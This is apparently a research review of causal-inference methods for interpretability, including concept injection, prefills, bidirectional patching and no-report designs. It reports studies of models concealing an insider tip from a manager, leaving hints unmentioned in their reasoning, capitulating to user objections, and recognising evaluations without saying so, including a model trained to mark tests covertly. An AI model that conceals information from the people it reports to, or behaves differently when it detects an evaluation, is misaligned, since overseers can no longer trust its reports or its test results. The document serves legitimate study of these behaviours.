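Sorting by cause also picks out by-products, and B is the simplest kind. A real bread vector probably activates features for flour, ovens and breakfast, and all of them will differ sharply between injected and uninjected runs whether or not the model uses them to detect anything. Injecting many concepts and keeping only the features that respond to most of them would filter out by-products like B. With 500 concepts, B's gap would shrink to 0.002 while D's stayed at 1. In Gemma, however, this filter would probably also discard part of the mechanism, because many of the evidence carriers that Macar and colleagues found respond to one subject each, as by-products do. Resetting these carriers makes the gate more active, which shows that they are part of the mechanism.

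*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examines ten SAE features that respond to particular names in particular grammatical roles. It compares how selective each feature is with how much removing it degrades the model's output. The most selective features, for Sid, Eve and Adam, had small effects, while less selective ones, for Jane, Tom and Mary, had larger effects. The correlation between selectivity and effect was −0.56. With ten features, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.88 to 0.11, so the two may be unrelated, but even then selectivity would be a poor way to rank causes.

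### Crossing the cause with the answer

R appears in the cause-sorted comparison because injections lead to yes answers. To break that link, the researcher also sets the answer, independently of the injection, and measures the features in all four combinations of injection and answer.

| | Answer forced to "No" | Answer forced to "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| No injection | D off, R off | D off, R on |
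| Injection | D on, R off | D on, R on |

The injection changes D by 1 and R by 0, averaged over the two answers. The answer changes D by 0 and R by 1, averaged over the two injection conditions. This separates D from R completely, which ordinary trials could not do, because a model with no false alarms never answers "Yes" without an injection. A feature that is on only when an injection and a "Yes" occur together would show up as an interaction, because the answer would change it by 1 on injected trials and by 0 on the others.

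Researchers usually force an answer with a prefill, which is text they place at the start of the model's reply. Macar and colleagues used one to separate noticing an injection from naming the concept. They began the reply with a statement that the model had detected a thought and let it complete the sentence. Resetting the gate features, which removes about three-quarters of spontaneous reports, lowered correct naming after the prefill only from 57.7% to 46.2%. The gates therefore matter much more for the yes-or-no answer than for access to the concept.

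A prefill comes after the prompt, so it can't alter any activation at the last prompt token. A feature that prepares a "yes" at that token will still follow the answer the model would have given without the prefill. The prefill therefore crosses the injection only with features that react to the emitted word. Setting the answer earlier, for example with an instruction in the prompt to reply "Yes" whatever the truth, should also control the features that prepare the word. But it may bypass the stage at which the model would normally decide, so a decision feature can look like D, R or neither.

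An answer can have a very strong influence on a model's later states. Shkolnikov told two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Asked later which option they had chosen, they spread their answers across all ten. When he let random sampling pick an option and left it in the conversation, the models later preferred that option in about 99% of cases, and their explanations matched it. Many features measured after a forced answer are therefore likely to track that answer, including features that look like reasons for it.

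Reversing the question is a milder intervention than forcing the answer, and it works on the same principle as the randomised answer codes used with truth probes. In another of Shkolnikov's experiments, the model plays a trading agent who has used a non-public tip and must report to a manager. He varied whether the manager already knew about the tip and measured the model's preference between the two answers before sampling. With positively framed questions, Gemma's preference for concealment was 59 points higher when the manager didn't know about the tip than when the manager did. With negatively framed questions, it was 8 points higher. For Qwen, the differences were 25 points and 1 point.

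The negative framing seems to swap which word conceals. If so, these figures can be divided into an effect on concealment and a fixed push towards "No". The push would raise concealment under one framing and lower it under the other, so half the sum estimates the effect on concealment and half the difference estimates the push. These estimates are about 33 and 26 points for Gemma, and 13 and 12 for Qwen. Someone who had used only the positive framing would have estimated the effect of the manager's ignorance on concealment at nearly twice its size. The calculation assumes that the two parts add, which they may not.

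Changing the weights is a more drastic way to alter the answer. Zhao and colleagues report that the harmfulness signal at the instruction token stayed largely the same after a model was fine-tuned to accept harmful requests. This is consistent with an upstream representation that the fine-tuning did not change, although fine-tuning can change much besides the answer.

### Patching in both directions

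The crossed design separates D from R but not D from B, since D and B both vary with the injection and not with the answer. To separate D from B, the researcher needs to know whether the injection affects the answer through the feature. Mediation analysis addresses this question. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) applied it to language models to find the neurons and attention heads through which a change of gender in the prompt affects biased output.

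Let x be 1 with an injection and 0 without one. Let M(x) be the value that the candidate mechanism takes naturally in each case, and let Y(x, m) be the outcome when the researcher sets the candidate to m. Averaged over trials,

total effect = E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))]

indirect effect = E[Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))]

direct effect = E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))]

The indirect effect comes from installing the injected value in an uninjected run. It is the part of the injection's influence that the candidate can deliver alone. The direct effect is what remains when the researcher injects the vector but holds the candidate at its uninjected value. (The 2020 study divides the two outcomes instead of subtracting them, which gives a proportional change.)

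Patching in the other direction restores the uninjected value in an injected run:

restoration effect = E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))]

This is the indirect-effect formula given at the start, with the replacement value taken from the paired run. Restoring the candidate and installing it can give different results. If the report requires both the candidate and some second effect of the injection, restoring the candidate removes the report, but installing it alone does not produce one. If either is enough, installing the candidate produces the report, but restoring it does not remove the report. A study that patches in only one direction can therefore miss a real cause.

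*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) makes the disagreement measurable with an exact identity. Write Y₀₀ for the normal uninjected run and Y₁₁ for the normal injected run. Let Y₀₁ be the uninjected run with the candidate's injected value, and Y₁₀ the injected run with its uninjected value. Then

Y₁₁ − Y₀₀ = (Y₀₁ − Y₀₀) + (Y₁₀ − Y₀₀) + (Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀)

The effect can be split into an indirect effect, a direct effect and an interaction. That study transplants activity between runs to see whether the activity acts through the queries of a later component. Nearly the whole effect passed through the queries. The direct effect was zero in every model, and the interaction amounted to at most one case in 512.

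The gate features that Macar and colleagues found give a less clear-cut result. Uninjected runs produce essentially no reports, so Y₀₀ is about zero. Of the 39.5% detection rate in normal injected runs, the indirect effect accounts for 25.1 points and the direct effect for 10.1, which leaves an interaction of 4.3 points. The gates therefore produce most of their effect on their own. The 25.1% is the best result over sets of different sizes, so the interaction may be a little larger than this calculation suggests. The detection rate also depends on a threshold, because each answer counts as either yes or no, so two influences that add inside the network can appear to interact. Repeating the calculation on the margin between the "Yes" and "No" logits would reduce that problem.

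In the worked example, suppose that the injection acts through D, and D acts through R. Resetting either D or R on injected trials lowers reports from 40% to zero, while resetting B changes nothing. Mediation therefore eliminates the by-product but doesn't distinguish the detector from the response feature, because the effect passes through both. To find their order, the researcher uses one feature as the outcome for the other. Resetting D turns R off, while resetting R leaves D on. Mueller and colleagues note that the outcome in the formula can be any number inside the network. They mention that ACDC, a circuit-discovery method, uses this to work backwards, first finding components that affect the output and then components that affect those.

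Studies that install a candidate also need control trials, because an increase in yes answers may only reflect more false alarms. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues added one direction to a model under different prompts. With one prompt, the share of trials on which the model reported an injection rose from zero to 80%. The model gave what they count as a clean introspective report on 38.7% of trials, and it raised one false alarm on 12 neutral images. With their standard prompt, the same direction raised the false alarm rate to 83%, and the model reported thoughts, such as "apple", that nobody had injected. Yes answers rose in both cases, but only the first result suggests that the direction let the model report information it already had.

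A cause with several possible values allows a stricter test. In *What Would Falsify It?*, the cause is a cue that names one wrong option. A site counts only if replacing one cue's representation with another's moves the output towards the newly named option more than a matched intervention that carries no information about which option the cue names. A patch that merely disrupts the model would therefore fail. The crossed head patches in Qwen, Llama and Gemma met a similar standard, since they moved the answer to the position that the router heads' new input specified.

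### Fresh trials and a study that sorts both ways

Each of these tests can succeed by chance if the researcher has already searched many features and layers on the same data. The last step is to fix the candidate, layer, strength and measure of success, then run new trials.

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, took this step carefully and came closest to directly comparing the two ways of sorting on the same models. They asked eight models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, factual questions. A user then objected to the answer, and the model replied again. A "flip" is a change from a right answer to a wrong one, and a "hold" is a right answer that the model keeps.

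Aamir and Bin Adil sorted episodes by cause, comparing those with and without an objection, and the resulting direction separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.000 in all eight models. When they sorted by output, comparing flips with holds, the AUROCs were between 0.569 and 0.778. The higher score doesn't mean that the first direction explains capitulation better, because the objection is visible in the prompt and a direction that merely registers it would score perfectly. Aamir and Bin Adil use the perfect score only to confirm that their method can find a direction at all. Every flip and every hold follows an objection, so a feature that is on for any objection shows no gap between them, just as D showed none among the injected trials.

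Which direction affects behaviour is a separate question. They ablated only the direction that separates flips from holds, removing it at every layer and testing on questions they had not used to find it.

| Model | AUROC, flips against holds | Change in flip rate after removal | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 points | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 points | −8.3 to −1.2 |
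| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 points | −2.0 to +4.8 |

They conclude that the quality of a probe predicts its causal relevance. Three models are weak evidence for that, and the effects in the two Qwen models are too imprecise to tell apart. The 7B result is still good evidence that a direction found by sorting trials by output can affect the behaviour used to sort them. It doesn't show that the direction is upstream, because removing a readiness to apologise and switch answers would also reduce flips.

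Their scan of attention heads shows how high a score a search can find by chance. They shuffled the flip and hold labels within each question, which destroys any real relationship between heads and labels, and recorded the best score among Qwen2.5-7B's 784 heads each time. In one shuffle in twenty, the best head reached an AUROC of about 0.82 or more. Each head was scored on questions left out when fitting it, but that doesn't prevent these chance results if the researcher uses the same scores to choose the head.

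Fresh trials should also vary the wording. In earlier work with one sentence per type of objection, Aamir and Bin Adil found a large difference between emotional and plain objections in a one-billion-parameter Llama model (odds ratio 4.0). With five paraphrases of each type, the odds ratio was 0.86 and no longer distinguishable from 1. Testing new questions with the old sentences could have kept reproducing the original difference. Replication likewise doesn't reveal that a feature is a response feature, because a response feature will separate yes from no on every new set of trials.

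### States the model would not reach by itself

Forcing answers and patching activations both take the model outside its ordinary behaviour. One danger with forced answers is that some features may respond to a conflict between the forced answer and the one the model would have given. In the worked example, a forced "Yes" conflicts with the model's own answer on all uninjected trials and 60% of injected ones, while a forced "No" conflicts on no uninjected trials and 40% of injected ones. A feature that responds only to the conflict would show an average answer effect of 0.6 and an injection effect of zero, so the researcher could mistake it for a response feature. Unlike R, however, it would also show an interaction of −0.8.

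*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a design that suits this problem. It treats detection of a prefill and resistance to it as outcomes, and estimates how each depends on whether the prefill takes the model's side or the opposite one, whether it is in the model's own voice or a foreign one, and how these two factors interact. An injection study could do a similar analysis by recording the model's preference just before the prefill.

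Patched activations can produce the expected answer by a route that the network never uses. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, construct a small case. A network reads four numbers and assigns class A if the sum of three hidden units is above zero. Natural examples of class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those of class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third hidden unit computes

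ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

which is zero for all four. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class-B example gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network now answers A with a score of 0.5. The entire score comes from the third unit, which no natural input activates. A researcher who looked only at the answer would conclude that the patch had switched on the mechanism for class A.

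Grant and colleagues show that the change of answer disappears if they move the patched activation to the nearest point between the natural class-A examples. In this case that point is the average of the two examples, and the network doesn't assign that average to class A either. So a patch can fail this check because averages are unnatural or because a hidden route was involved.

A patch can also have effects that appear only when the context changes. In an extended version of the network, the patched state gives class A until a context value passes 0.75, and then class C, although the context alone would have to reach 1 to produce C. In real models, Grant and colleagues found that mean-difference patches, SAE reconstructions and a method that swaps learned subspaces all moved activations away from their natural distribution. Some of these departures have no effect on later layers, so Grant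 and colleagues don't conclude that such experiments are invalid. They recommend reporting units that become active only under the intervention and repeating the test in other contexts.

The choice of replacement value matters for the same reason. Mueller and colleagues warn that a value from another input, a constant such as zero, and added noise will each reveal different components. Taking the value from the paired uninjected run at least ensures that the component is in a state it can reach, though the combination of that state with an injected context may still be new. Concept injection also puts the model in an artificial state, so a circuit that passes every test above explains how the model responds to injected vectors, but separate evidence is needed to show what the circuit does in ordinary use.

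### When the researcher has only outputs

When the cause is unknown, or the data come from past conversations that can't be rerun, researchers can still reduce some of the bias with methods that require assumptions. The methods in the table draw on the review by Bridgeford and colleagues, who describe them for brain imaging.

| Method | Procedure | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Compare yes and no trials that share a question or prompt | Nothing else that affects both the feature and the answer differs within a pair |
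| Stratifying | Compare yes and no trials within groups of similar difficulty or topic | The groups capture every common cause, and each contains both answers |
| Weighting | Give more weight to kept trials that were unlikely to pass the filter | Measured variables explain who passes, and every kind of trial has some chance of passing |

Matching trials by question controls well for question difficulty, but it can introduce another confound. Aamir and Bin Adil averaged the difference between flips and holds within each question, which left 17 to 84 usable questions per model out of 568. A flip and a hold on the same question had to follow different types of objection, so the contrast also included the wording of the objection. They found a sign of this in layer 0. Attention heads there have barely begun to process the text and can't reflect a decision to give in, yet 57.1% of them in Qwen2.5-7B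 passed a threshold for separating flips from holds, compared with 25.0% in the middle layers. Testing a layer too early to contain the mechanism takes almost no extra work and would improve most output-sorted studies.

A response feature does not become a cause when researchers match or stratify trials, and both methods can hide the real cause. If the researcher in the worked example stratified by injection, D would have a gap of zero within the injected group. Matching on variables that the suspected cause influences is also unsafe, because some of them may be colliders. Researchers can use sensitivity analysis to estimate how strong an unmeasured common cause would have to be to explain an association, but a response feature can be associated with the output without a common cause, so it will easily pass this test.

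Weighting can correct the bias from a filter under some conditions. Suppose half the prompts are easy and pass the filter 80% of the time, and half are hard and pass 20% of the time. A feature is on in 90% of easy trials and 30% of hard ones, whether or not they pass. Its true average is 0.6, but its average among kept trials is 0.78. Weighting each kept trial by one over the pass rate for its difficulty restores 0.6. The weighted average is still wrong if the feature also predicts passing among equally difficult prompts. Weighting also can't account for kinds of trials that never pass. In the worked example, a filter for yes answers removes every uninjected trial, so weighting can't recover the comparison that would reveal D.

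Reporting all trials alongside the selected ones needs no such assumptions, and the gap between the two results equals the covariance formula given earlier. The discarded trials are often informative too. Aamir and Bin Adil excluded replies that withdrew an answer without giving another, and found that emotional objections caused fewer flips than plain ones in Qwen2.5-1.5B, with an odds ratio of 0.41. Counting the withdrawn answers as failures raised the odds ratio to 1.47, which reverses the comparison but is compatible with no difference. They also found that after an objection, Qwen2.5-7B corrected 19.4% of its wrong answers and abandoned a similar share of its right ones, 18.3%. Testing the direction on those corrections would show whether it represents giving in or just changing an answer.

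Their ablation also filters questions. Removing the direction also changed some of the models' first answers, so they kept only questions that the models answered correctly both with and without it. The intervention can therefore affect which questions are counted, and it would be useful to also report the flip rate over all questions in each condition.

The best use of output-only data is to suggest a cause that the researcher can then manipulate. If a refusal might depend on toxicity or on the mention of a demographic group, the researcher can write new prompts that vary each while holding the other fixed. The chosen features should respond to only one of the two. This test assumes that changing the prompt alters the suspected cause and little else. A feature that doesn't respond is a poor candidate, but one that does may still be a by-product and needs the patching tests.

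A test is harder to pass by accident if the hypothesis predicts that the effect will reverse. Shkolnikov told the trading agent to maximise returns and varied whether concealing the tip preserved or forfeited the gains. If the model were pursuing returns, concealment should have risen when it preserved the gains and fallen when it forfeited them. In Gemma, under positively framed questions, concealment rose in both cases, by 12 points and 3 points respectively. This result does not support the obvious explanation that the model conceals the tip to maximise returns, though the comparison was exploratory and the checks did not adequately show that the models had registered the payoffs.

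### A checklist

- List every point at which the model's output influenced the choice of trials, layers, features or strengths.
- State what the researcher varied, and what else that manipulation could have changed.
- Compare groups formed by the cause, using paired runs of the same prompt where possible.
- Vary the answer independently of the cause, and check that the forced answer comes early enough to affect the features under study.
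- Patch in both directions, with matched control patches and false alarm rates.
- Test the order of two candidates by using each as the outcome for the other.
- Look for components that become active only under the intervention.
- Fix the candidate before the final test, and use new prompts and wordings as well as new samples.
- Give the result for all trials next to the result for any selected subset.

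## Measuring an internal state without relying on the report

A researcher who assigns the cause still doesn't know whether a state is present on a particular trial, for example whether the model has registered an injection or recognised a test. Asking the model would mean sorting the trials by its output again. Neuroscientists who study consciousness faced this problem first, because a person's report is usually the only direct evidence of their experience.

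### Seen and unseen trials

In a typical experiment on consciousness, the researcher flashes a faint image that people notice about half the time, asks participants after each flash whether they saw it, and compares brain activity on seen and unseen trials. Stockart, Robin and colleagues (2026), in *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, point out that this comparison also picks up what comes before and after awareness. On seen trials, participants may have been more alert or attentive before the flash, and afterwards they have an image to remember and report. *No-Report Paradigms* (2015) argued that the demand for reports had biased the search for the neural basis of consciousness for decades.

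Pitts, Metzler and Hillyard (2014), in *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception*, compare the problem to finding out when the light inside a refrigerator is on, since anyone who opens the door to check will always find it on. They controlled both awareness and the need to report. They showed shapes and coloured lines for either 16 or 300 milliseconds before covering them with a mask, a pattern that interrupts perception. People almost never notice the short displays and nearly always notice the long ones, so researchers can infer awareness from the display time without asking. Participants had a task about the shapes in some blocks and about the coloured lines in others, so each stimulus was sometimes relevant and sometimes not. The same kind of crossed design separates the effect of an injection from the effect of an answer.

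In 18 participants, visible stimuli produced a negative voltage at the back of the head after about 200 to 240 milliseconds, whether or not they were relevant to the task. Only visible stimuli relevant to the task produced a strong P3b, a positive voltage at about 380 to 480 milliseconds that many researchers had taken for a sign of awareness. In an experiment that asks for a report on every trial, the stimulus is always relevant, so the P3b will differ between seen and unseen trials even if people can see without it.

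A no-report experiment still needs some evidence of what people saw. *Neural Correlates of Conscious Motion Perception* objects that participants in work by Pitts's group answered a questionnaire about the irrelevant stimuli only after a block of 600 trials, so they had to rely on their memory of something that had not mattered to them.

### Two ways to do without the report

Cohen, Dembski and colleagues (2024), in *Neural signatures of visual awareness independent of postperceptual processing*, used the shape of a curve to infer awareness. They showed a face for 8 milliseconds, followed by a mask at one of five evenly spaced delays. The delay rose steadily, but awareness jumped in the middle:

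| Delay from face to mask | 17 ms | 33 ms | 50 ms | 67 ms | 83 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces reported as seen | 1% | 4% | 58% | 89% | 95% |

A brain signal that tracks awareness should make the same jump, but one that tracks only stimulus strength should not. In the no-report half of the experiment, participants looked at the same faces but pressed a button only for an occasional green ring.

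The P3b was strong at the longer delays when the 25 participants reported faces, and absent at every delay when they gave no reports. An earlier signal called the N2, at 250 to 290 milliseconds over the front and centre of the head, tracked the jump only when participants gave no reports. Cohen and colleagues suspect that the P3b overlaps with the N2 and hides it. In an exploratory comparison, they found hints of the N2 in the half of their participants with the weakest P3b. If they are right, asking for a report can hide the signal of interest as well as add other signals to the list of candidates.

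The evidence for the N2 depends partly on finding no difference between the two shortest delays or between the two longest. In a group of 25, failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none. Cohen and colleagues also had to assume that people saw the faces equally often in both halves of the experiment.

In *Human visual consciousness involves large scale cortical and subcortical networks* (2022), Kronemer, Aksen and colleagues instead inferred awareness on each trial from people's eyes. They showed the same faint face throughout and asked for reports only when it appeared in certain parts of the screen. When people saw a face, their pupils widened, they blinked more and they made fewer microsaccades (tiny involuntary eye movements). A classifier used these signals to label the unreported faces as seen or unseen.

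An early negative voltage, at 175 to 225 milliseconds, distinguished seen from unseen faces about equally well with and without reports. Signals from about 275 milliseconds on, including the P3, were larger when people had to report. In brain scans, many regions responded in both conditions three seconds after the face, including some involved in attention and executive control. By six seconds, much of the remaining increase appeared only with reports.

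The eye signals are also outputs, and sorting by them has its own bias. Pupils also widen with general arousal. When Kronemer and colleagues applied the classifier to the gaps between faces, the gaps it labelled "seen" still showed more activity in arousal and attention regions. The voltage signals did not appear in the gaps. They then removed the activity linked to each eye measure, and most of the network remained. Any substitute for a report needs this check, because whatever drives the substitute will also differ between the groups it sorts.

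In both experiments, the late P3b faded without a report, but the results differed on which signals remained. Cohen and colleagues found that the early negativity did not follow the jump in awareness, while Kronemer and colleagues found that signals near 300 milliseconds depended on reporting. It is therefore easier to identify a signal that fades without a report than one that tracks awareness itself.

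Not every late signal is a by-product of reporting. In *Distinct electrophysiological correlates of low- and high-level visual consciousness*, Hense, Peters and colleagues (2026) showed 85 people a figure made of lines that was irrelevant to their task. Depending on what the researchers had told them, participants noticed nothing, noticed lines or recognised a face. The P3b at its usual site did not differ between the groups, but participants who recognised a face showed other positive voltages after 350 milliseconds. The design still filters by output, because the researchers excluded participants whose later description didn't match their group. However, it asks for only one report, after the main task.

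### What people do when nobody asks

Removing the question doesn't stop people from thinking about what they saw. With little else to do, a participant may silently name, remember or judge the stimulus, which the philosopher Ned Block calls the "bored monkey" problem. Duman, Ehmann and colleagues (2022), in *The No-Report Paradigm*, add that minds wander when people have no task, so brain activity in a no-report condition may reflect disengagement rather than perception alone.

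Researchers usually give participants another task to keep them from reflecting on stimuli they don't have to report. Kronemer and colleagues argue that their participants had less opportunity to reflect on the unreported faces because they were also waiting for faces they had to report. But a second task can draw attention away from the stimulus and so weaken the experience that researchers want to measure.

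Chen, Cheng and Hsieh (2022), in *P3b Does Not Reflect Perceived Contrasts*, tested that possibility. They showed people striped patterns with a contrast of 0.6 on their scale and later asked them to adjust a pattern until it matched what they had seen. The average setting was 0.566 after the report condition and 0.326 after the no-report condition, so the P3b might have faded because the experience was fainter. They then asked for reports on patterns with a contrast of 0.6 or 0.3 and found a similar P3b for both. This makes fainter experience a less likely explanation, though the evidence is a lack of difference in 20 people, and the contrast settings came from memory.

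Reflection is harder to rule out. Stockart and colleagues note that the no-report studies they reviewed separate experience from outward reports but not from judgements people keep to themselves.

### A "no" that follows detection

Researchers who study language models can set the state themselves and record every activation, whatever the model answers. In the experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, the injection is applied at layers 21 to 42 during the first turn and ends before the question begins. It can still affect the answer because it changes the keys and values, which are vectors that a transformer computes from the activations. The model stores a key and a value for each token at each layer and uses them to process later tokens. The first reply is fixed text, so the model can't detect the injection from odd wording in its own output.

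With a plain prompt, the model answered "no" after an injection, even though its intermediate layers carried a signal for "yes". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then added to the prompt the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how a transformer can use its earlier internal states. The probability of "yes" after an injection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while the false positive rate rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%.

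This greatly affects a study that sorts trials by output. Suppose a researcher samples one answer from each of 1,000 injected and 1,000 uninjected runs, and a detector feature is active on every injected run and no others.

| | Plain prompt | Prompt with document |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" answers, injected runs | 3 | 399 |
| "Yes" answers, uninjected runs | 2 | 8 |
| Detector active among "yes" runs | 60% | 98% |
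| Detector active among "no" runs | 50% | 38% |
| Gap | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The detector behaves identically under both prompts, but its gap is six times as large when the prompt includes the document. With the plain prompt, half the runs in the "no" group were injected, so a researcher who assumed that none of them had the state would be wrong about 997 runs.

Holding the injection fixed and changing the prompt could help show what happens between detection and report. A feature that responds to the injection under both prompts may carry the evidence, while one that responds only with the document may belong to a later stage. But besides changing the model's willingness to answer, the document gives it more altered tokens to draw on, because the document is part of the first turn. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues included filler text of the same length, which allows a check on this. When the question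 correctly described an injection into the activations, average accuracy on injected and uninjected runs was 50% without a document, at most 57% with filler or an unrelated text, and 70% with the document on introspection. Length alone therefore can't explain most of the gain.

When the model was asked a vaguer question, whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", accuracy was 68% without a document and highest, at 84%, with meaningless filler. That question may be easier because the model can answer it from the concept itself, without detecting the interference. Results also differ between models. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document on introspection reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. A prompt that brings out reports in one model can suppress them in another, so a low reporting rate under one prompt is weak evidence of how often the state is present.

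The intermediate signal also needs careful interpretation, because the logit lens is better at detecting states that already resemble an answer. A rise in "yes" at layer 48 could itself be a response feature that the last layers then suppress, and this method could miss any earlier evidence of the injection.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked the model to choose the injected concept from a numbered list of nine. They measured the mutual information between the injected and chosen concepts, which can be at most log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. With the direct question, mutual information rose from 0.61 bits without a document to 1.05 bits with the document on introspection. It reached 1.66 bits with a poetic prompt and a text on the history of human introspection. Under that prompt, the model chose "programming" 99.9% of the time when it was injected, but never chose "cats" or "bread" when those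 were injected.

The researchers shuffled the list, so a tendency to write the concept's name can't explain the result. But with the prompt that worked best for naming the concept, detection was at chance. Information about a concept can therefore persist in a model that shows no sign of recognising an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept Lederman and Mahowald's earlier point that reading the concept shows that the effects of steering persist, not that the model recognises them.

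### Hints that the reasoning never mentions

A model's written reasoning can leave out a cause in much the same way. In a common test, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours a certain option. They keep only the trials on which the model switches to that option, and count the reasoning as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found that at least 80% of those trials failed the test in three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

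They then used mediation analysis to test whether the hint had still acted through the reasoning. To measure the direct effect, they added the hint but kept the reasoning the model had written without it. To measure the indirect effect, they removed the hint but gave the model the reasoning it had written under the hint. Each effect was the resulting change in the probability of the hinted answer. For the professor's hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero in all three models on all three datasets, so reasoning that the judge had classed as silent about the hint still moved the model towards the hinted answer.

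The direct effect was usually larger when a metadata tag revealed the answer, while more of the hint's influence passed through the reasoning when black squares marked the favoured option. A researcher who assumed that unmentioned hints had no effect would miss both routes.

The indirect effect doesn't show that the reasoning describes the model's internal process, because text that argues for the hinted option, or states it as a conclusion, can change the answer without reflecting how the model arrived at it. The judge that looked for mentions of the hint also found only 31% of those that people identified, so some of the supposedly unmentioned hints may have been mentioned. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two other tests on reasoning with no hint words and reached the same conclusions, but they don't describe this check for the mediation analysis.

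A single reply that doesn't mention a hint is also weak evidence that the model never mentions it. Zaman and Srivastava sampled many replies per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k replies would mention the hint. For Gemma-3-4B and the professor's hint, this chance reached nearly 0.9 with 16 replies. If every reply were equally likely to mention the hint, a chance of only 13% per reply would be enough to produce that figure, since 1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁶ ≈ 0.89. For the metadata and black-square hints, extra samples made little difference in the three smaller models. Repeated sampling can therefore reveal occasional reports, but it can't detect an influence that the model almost never mentions.

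### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is harder to study than an injection or a hint, because the researcher doesn't know on which prompts the model recognises a test. Researchers usually count verbalised awareness, in which the model writes in its reasoning that it may be facing an evaluation. This count leaves out unverbalised awareness, which is recognition that the model doesn't put into words.

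How often a model identifies evaluations when asked and how often it mentions them unprompted can move in opposite directions. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite tests by the UK AI Security Institute of two Anthropic models. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Counting mentions alone would suggest that the newer model was less aware. But a correct answer afterwards doesn't prove that the model recognised the test while working on it, since the question itself can prompt it to do so.

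Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared an internal measure with what models wrote. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts, sorting the prompts by cause, in this case whether the model was talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. In six open-weight models, the probe separated benchmark questions from real users' messages with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. These two sources also differ in topic, style and length, so the score doesn't prove that the models recognised a test.

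They then sampled three replies to each of 1,000 benchmark prompts and had another model rate each reply from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3. Across all models and layers, the correlation between the probe's score and this rating stayed below 0.19 in absolute value, and in four of the six models the probe at the best layer did no better than random directions.

The small correlation is less damaging to the probe than it looks, because at least 93.9% of each model's replies received a rating of 0. If a share p of replies shows any awareness, and the ratings reduce to yes or no, the rank correlation is approximately

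ρ = (2 × AUROC − 1) × √(3p(1 − p))

Even a perfect probe would reach a correlation of only about 0.41 in Olmo3-32B, where p was 6.1%, and 0.07 in Nemotron3-49B, where p was 0.17%. In Qwen3-32B, the highest observed correlation, 0.188, would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.74. The best random direction reached 0.134, or an AUROC of about 0.67, so much of that apparent success could come from searching many layers. The comparison with random directions is therefore better evidence that the relationship is weak than the size of the correlation is.

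Adding the probe's direction to the activations increased verbalised awareness. At the most effective settings, the average rating rose by about 0.2 in Olmo3-32B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 1.5 in Qwen3-8B. As in the steering experiments described earlier, adding a direction can produce a report even when the direction doesn't predict when the report will occur. Adding it might give the model an impression of being tested, or it might just make words about evaluators more likely.

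### A model trained to mark its own recognition

To get a label for each prompt, Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to signal when it recognized an evaluation without saying so. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that add the symbol § to their answers when they believe someone is evaluating them. They then trained it on edited examples to keep § in its answers but not mention § or the evaluation in its reasoning.

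The marker responded strongly to what the system prompt said about the situation. These rates come from three of the test sets:

| Prompts | Identified as a marking model | Also told it is an evaluation | Also told it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU exam questions | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| HarmBench harmful requests | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| WildChat user messages | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |

Without such a statement, the marker mostly tracked whether the prompt looked like a test question. Its appearance correlated at 0.42 with the original model's remarks that a prompt resembled a test question, but at −0.09 with the model's remarks that somebody might be testing its intentions. The training examples may have encouraged this, because Donnelly and colleagues kept benchmark runs only when the marker appeared and ordinary conversations only when it didn't.

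They used the marker to test three kinds of method: linear probes, the Jacobian Lens (which estimates the words an activation would promote through later layers) and Activation Oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations). They built all of them on the original model, which had never learned the marker's meaning, and read the activations before the marker appeared. The best version of each gave these median AUROCs over four test sets:

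| Method | Median AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.661 |
| Jacobian Lens | 0.717 |
| Activation Oracle | 0.632 |

None of the methods reliably beat chance across the test sets. The Jacobian Lens reached 0.821 on the user messages but only 0.516 on the Triggers set. The medians are probably too high, because each comes from the best of many variants on the same data. In BBH, one of the four test sets, the prompt's first word ("Answer" or "Make") predicted the marker with an AUROC of 0.973, so a good score there could reflect the prompt's format.

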